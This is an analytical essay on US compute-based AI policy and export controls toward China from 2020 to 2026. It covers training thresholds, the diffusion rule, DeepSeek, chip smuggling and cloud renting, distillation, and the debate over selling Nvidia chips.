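A compute threshold is useful because a developer knows how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet say what the model will be able to do. Its weakness is that algorithms keep getting more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a model that required 10^26 operations in 2023 would require an eighth of that in 2026, and its developer would not have to report it. The drafters set a lower threshold for biology, which shows that they did not treat compute alone as a measure of danger.

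Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a wartime law, and that BIS had the authority to collect the reports. Developers therefore had to report their largest models to the same office that policed chip exports. He stressed that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". His involvement in the order is well documented, but this evidence does not link him to the choice of 10^26.

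### The memorandum and the diffusion rule

The executive order called for a National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden signed in October 2024. Buchanan says he worked on it. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, he said the memorandum started from the premise that AI ranks with nuclear and space technology, but that private companies invented it without the Pentagon's money. He said the government therefore understands AI less well than it understood earlier inventions and has less control over it. The memorandum directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt general-purpose models, and Buchanan's own office to study what was holding up the power supply for data centres.

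At the same event, Buchanan listed what modern AI requires: capital, chips, data and electricity. He was "not really worried" about the first three in America. He no longer included algorithms, and he divided compute, which he had discussed in 2020 mostly as a matter of chips, into chips, the money to buy them and the power to run them. Training runs had grown so much that governments could no longer plan for compute without considering the electricity grid. In January 2025 Biden signed an order to make federal land available for AI data centres.

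The administration's last major measure was the AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued the same month. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) had reported in December that officials were considering a cap on chip sales to countries worldwide. The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Each of the roughly 120 remaining countries could import chips with a combined processing performance of up to 790 million through 2027, or more if the buyer obtained special approval. That limit equaled about 50,000 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Large American cloud companies could exceed the caps if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one of the capped countries.

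The number that BIS had devised in 2022 to describe one chip was now the unit for rationing computing power to whole countries. Developers also needed permission to export the parameters of any model trained above the earlier threshold of 10^26 operations, unless they had already published them. This requirement covered trained models with general uses, which Flynn's brief had missed in 2020.

In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declined to criticise the latest controls and said that "interactions with the administration have been great", according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025). But in January, one of his vice presidents called the diffusion rule a "regulatory morass" and said officials had drafted it in secret. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, so it hardly had time to work.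 Buchanan was the White House's special advisor on AI when BIS issued the rule, so he very likely helped to shape it, though this is an inference from his job.

### The influence of the paper

The evidence that Buchanan and his colleagues influenced these policies is stronger than the evidence that "The AI Triad" did. Buchanan thanks Chhabra and Collins in the paper's acknowledgements, and both joined him in the White House a few months later. They evidently knew the argument before they took office. It is unclear from this whether the paper persuaded them, and they may just as well have helped to persuade Buchanan.

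Buchanan gives the paper no special role in his own account of how he came to his views. He credits the 2020 scaling-laws research and GPT-3, and the article he mentions is the one in Foreign Affairs, which, unlike the paper, recommended a course of action. The Wire China credits reports that Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan wrote at CSET in favour of controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It also quotes Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, who considers CSET and the congressional commission the two most influential outside institutions on the question. The commission recommended export controls in a 2021 report. McGuire, who worked on that report, says the Trump administration had already shown that Washington had the legal tools. The officials would therefore have had a case for controls, and a precedent, even without "The AI Triad".

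Nor does the 2022 rule argue from the three inputs. Where its authors write of a "triad", they mean China's nuclear forces.

The paper's effect on vocabulary is much clearer. Sastry and colleagues adopted the term "AI triad" in their study of compute governance, the Aspen Institute and the Mercatus Center used it in guides for policymakers, and at least one course has assigned the paper. Most likely, the paper made a small group's existing beliefs easier to teach, and the group's other writings and government jobs did more to change policy.

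Critics have objected to the group itself. CSET began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon described a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers, many of them paid by the same foundation, who were placing fears of catastrophe at the top of Washington's agenda. Critics of the network worried that this would favour the leading AI companies and draw attention away from present harms such as bias. Buchanan disclosed to ChinaTalk that he now advises one of those companies, Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about his favourable view of the controls.

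Parts of his account in the interview are relevant to this charge, though he was not answering it. The proposals took almost two years to get through several departments. Once in force, the controls survived lobbying by Nvidia, which had far more money at stake than any foundation, and both parties in Congress supported them. The donors' money helps explain why a group with detailed plans for chip controls was ready to enter government in January 2021, when few other people in Washington were working on the subject. It explains much less about why Biden and Sullivan adopted the plans, since the Trump administration had begun restricting China's chip industry before any of the group took office.

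## How the case for computing power has held up

In 2020 Buchanan had only a few years of data to show that compute drives AI, that the West could keep compute from China, and that China would struggle to replace it. Since then AI companies have spent heavily on compute, China has been subject to export controls, and analysts have begun counting chips.

### Compute and algorithms since 2025

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their own computing power faster than that by taking a growing share of the world's supply. Their share cannot grow forever, and Epoch AI doubts that total production could speed up much to compensate, since spending on AI already approaches $1 trillion a year.

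This spending shows what AI companies believe about compute, and they could be wrong. OpenAI's o1 gave more direct evidence in September 2024. Its scores on hard mathematics problems rose both with the compute used to train it and with the compute it used to work out each answer, so compute now matters after training as well. Buchanan's July 2025 New York Times essay, *America Will Come to Regret Selling A.I. Chips to China*, cites a forecast that running finished models would account for more than 70 percent of AI's computing needs by 2026.

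Algorithms have improved quickly too. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a reference page, gives Epoch AI's estimate that the algorithmic efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. The compute needed to match a fixed level of performance therefore falls like this:

compute needed after t months = original compute × 2^(−t/8)

A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly the scale of GPT-4, would take about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a year later and 1.25 × 10^24 after two years. These estimates are very uncertain, and the one-year figure could be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.5 × 10^24.

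If a country has a seventh of its rival's compute, better algorithms would let it match the rival's present models in about 22 months, at the central estimate. By then the rival would have applied the same algorithms to more chips and moved ahead again. A compute lead can therefore last for years without keeping any particular capability from a follower for long. This is a serious limit if the worry is a specific danger, such as a model that can break into power grids, but a smaller one if the worry is who has the best model.

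The same numbers don't settle whether compute or algorithms have contributed more. Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8 times a year, and compute has probably contributed more. But if it doubles every five months, it grows 5.3 times a year, and algorithms have contributed more. The two are also hard to separate, because compute can be used to find better algorithms. Buchanan mentioned to ChinaTalk that AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system, had found a way to do the matrix multiplication used in training 23 percent faster.

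### What DeepSeek showed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. The release alarmed investors and, according to the Washington think tank Brookings, showed that Chinese AI was much further along than many people had suspected.

DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a reported $5.6 million. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only about ten times GPT-3's total, though V3 is a far better model.

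DeepSeek showed how much good algorithms can save, but it did not show that chips had stopped mattering. It also did not show that the controls had failed to block the chips they restricted, because the 2022 rule allowed the H800. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

DeepSeek's later difficulties support Buchanan's argument. In 2025 he wrote a second New York Times essay, *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy*, with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. It points out that DeepSeek's chief executive named access to chips as the company's biggest impediment. The company reportedly tried and failed to train a model on Chinese chips in the summer of 2025, and it blamed limited compute when its next release trailed American models. The failed training run is stronger evidence than the chief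 executive's statement, since he may prefer to blame chips rather than his engineers. Chip analysts at SemiAnalysis also found that DeepSeek's models still ran mostly on Western hardware.

SemiAnalysis adds that scarcity has made Chinese companies more efficient. For example, they handle users' requests in large batches and use separate chips for processing a prompt and generating the answer. American companies with far more chips can use any of these methods that the Chinese companies publish.

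### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is wider when measured by ownership. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

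Huawei designs China's best AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI expects the company to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia that are nearly seven times as powerful on average. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

In both essays, Buchanan repeated the Trump administration's statement that China could make only about 200,000 AI chips a year, whereas Epoch puts Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000. The figures may differ partly because they count different chips as Chinese. Huawei's leading Ascend chip that year contained silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, according to a teardown. China was assembling more chips than Buchanan suggested, but his conclusion still holds because 800,000 weaker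 chips are few compared with Nvidia's 4.5 million.

Chinese buyers have gone to great trouble to get more computing power, through smugglers and data centres abroad. This is the best evidence that the export controls caused China's small share of computing power, which the share alone does not prove. Since the autumn of 2025, though, Beijing has also turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell, so the controls are no longer the only cause of China's shortage.

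### Ways round the controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The low end is the firmest, because indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. CNAS (2025) had estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade records are a separate clue, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

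Smuggling on this scale matters much more to China than to the overall balance. It would have increased China's compute by half, but Nvidia's manufacturers will produce the same amount in about ten days of 2026. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best objection to his policy was that the government could not enforce it, but that he disagreed. The estimates suggest he was right about the size of the American lead but too confident about enforcement.

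Renting may be the larger gap. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more than four times all the compute inside China. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. If the true amount is near the top of the range, the 72-to-10 split is a poor measure of the compute Chinese developers can use.

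Chinese factories have also kept buying chipmaking equipment. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, said that exports of this equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. BIS might restrict one of a company's factories but not another across the street. These purchases have helped China make more chips, but its chips are still less advanced than Taiwan's. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect China to build advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

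No chip rule covers distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's owner pays for most of the compute, and the other company gets the result as training data. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors.

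In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The report quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese development called it one factor among several. Either way, distillation weakens the link between a country's chips and its models, but whoever uses it still depends on someone else to build the better model first.

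### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose 14-fold, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Chinese regulators have helped create the demand. IFP recounts that by autumn 2025 they had banned purchases of Nvidia's H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. Buchanan and Pottinger mention reports of a further $70 billion in state investment.

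But Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency well before the controls, and Buchanan and Pottinger estimate that the effort has cost around $200 billion since 2014. Demand and money are also not enough to produce chips. Huawei's scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile will run out during the year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

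The chip controls have probably helped Huawei find customers, as Buchanan warned in 2020, while the controls on equipment and memory have limited what it can sell them. Flynn predicted roughly this when he gave priority to equipment controls. Forecasts differ on how long the limits will last. Futurum expects China to stop needing foreign AI chips in 2027 or 2028, and Epoch expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. Both could be right, since China could stop needing foreign chips well before its own are as good.

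### US policy since January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, which ended the requirement to report large training runs. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The 2022 and 2023 limits on chips sold directly to China remained.

For a few months the new administration was stricter than the old one. In April 2025 it required a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's export rules, and Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on July 10. Four days later, according to Rhodium Group, Nvidia announced that the White House had assured it that licences would be granted. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

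Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume chip sales so that China would resume shipments of critical materials. Buchanan saw no such bargain, noting that China tightened its own controls on critical minerals and battery technology the day after the United States reversed course.

On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, about six times as powerful as the H20, for a 25 percent fee. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a sharp break in strategy but argued that its effect would depend on whether Washington sold millions of chips or released small numbers slowly. According to Brookings, Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing objected, and no H200s had reached them by mid-May 2026.

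In November 2026 Huang resigned after revelations about his relationship with an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over the case, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Lutnick over his department's reluctance to act against Megaspeed.

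BIS issued a new rule in the middle of that month. Its own announcement, BIS (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule took effect on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
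- "Significant" means a combined processing performance above 12 million. At about 15,800 for each H100, that is roughly 760 chips, and linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
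- Most of the diffusion rule is formally gone, including the controls on exporting a model's parameters.

BIS has tightened its control of compute and given up its control of finished models. Chris McGuire, Buchanan's former White House colleague, called the rule "the first good-faith effort" in a year and a half to close loopholes. The rule's effect will depend heavily on the Commerce Department, which has to enforce it and had resisted it for some time.

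On November 23 the department finally restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations. By that day Huang had returned as chief executive, as Smith, Detrow and Jarenwattananon (2026) reported in *Ex-White House AI advisor weighs in on national security*. In early December the remote-access rule was in force but still open to public comment, and the policy of selling H200s remained in place. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, want Congress to close the remaining loopholes. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) had listed the lack of a permanent legal framework as one weakness of the controls, and the policy reversals since 2025 illustrate that weakness.

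### The dispute over selling chips

Buchanan's position on exports has hardly changed. In the July 2025 essay he called the H20 decision a "profound mistake" that gave up America's greatest point of leverage. He added that Nvidia could have used the H20's memory in chips for American companies. He discloses in the essay that he advises Anthropic, which Rhodium Group describes as the leading advocate of stricter controls. His client therefore has a stake in the question, though he held the same view in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

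Buchanan has changed his view of how much computing power can achieve alone. He told ChinaTalk that a lead in computing power "buys us time", and that a government that wastes the time gets "zero points". In his view, America could build the best models and still lose if its armed forces were slow to use them, just as Britain and France invented the tank but Germany used it better.

Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, ask the government to help with what companies cannot supply alone. One need is electricity. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, and China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Buchanan and Collins also want more visas for foreign researchers and protection against spies, who might steal a model's parameters or efficient training methods. They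 write that progress depends as much on talented people as on computing power. Buchanan's article in the same magazine five years earlier had presented computing power as the secret of dominance.

Nvidia argues that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance, while sales keep it dependent on American technology. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argues similarly that withdrawing from China would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the money to compete abroad. Beijing's refusal of the H20 and H200 counts against this argument, because a government that fears dependence can decline to buy. It also counts against Buchanan's expectation that the H20 would enter China in large numbers and revive companies like DeepSeek.

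Both sides are relying on uncertain predictions about China's chip industry. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 (see table).

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and supervised renting | 5 times | 3 times |
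| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the larger lead in either column, but Nvidia argues that the policy determines which column applies. If enforcement caused fast growth and sales would have kept it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give a larger lead before then, since Rhodium expects it to produce a 12-fold lead in 2027, compared with sevenfold with sales.

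The value of a temporary lead depends on whether AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors. Supporters of strict controls think that whoever first develops AI with this ability may keep the advantage permanently. Huang regards this ability as another step in ordinary progress. If he is right, a lead of a few years would be worth much less.

Wilkins (2026) rejects the aim itself, arguing in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* that "national security" is a vague name for protecting an American-led economic order from Chinese competition. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues more narrowly that controls meant for a few critical technologies have spread across much of the chip and computing industry. The controls grew from one test for chips in 2022 to licences for data centres worldwide in 2026, which supports his point, although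 each extension responded to a real way around the previous rule.

Wilkins's charge cannot explain everything, because China's armed forces have requested these chips in procurement documents that Buchanan and Pottinger cite. But in his July 2025 essay, Buchanan warns of damage to American dominance in AI and to American technology companies as well as to security. A reader who does not think the United States is entitled to dominance could accept his evidence about chips and still reject much of his case for withholding them.
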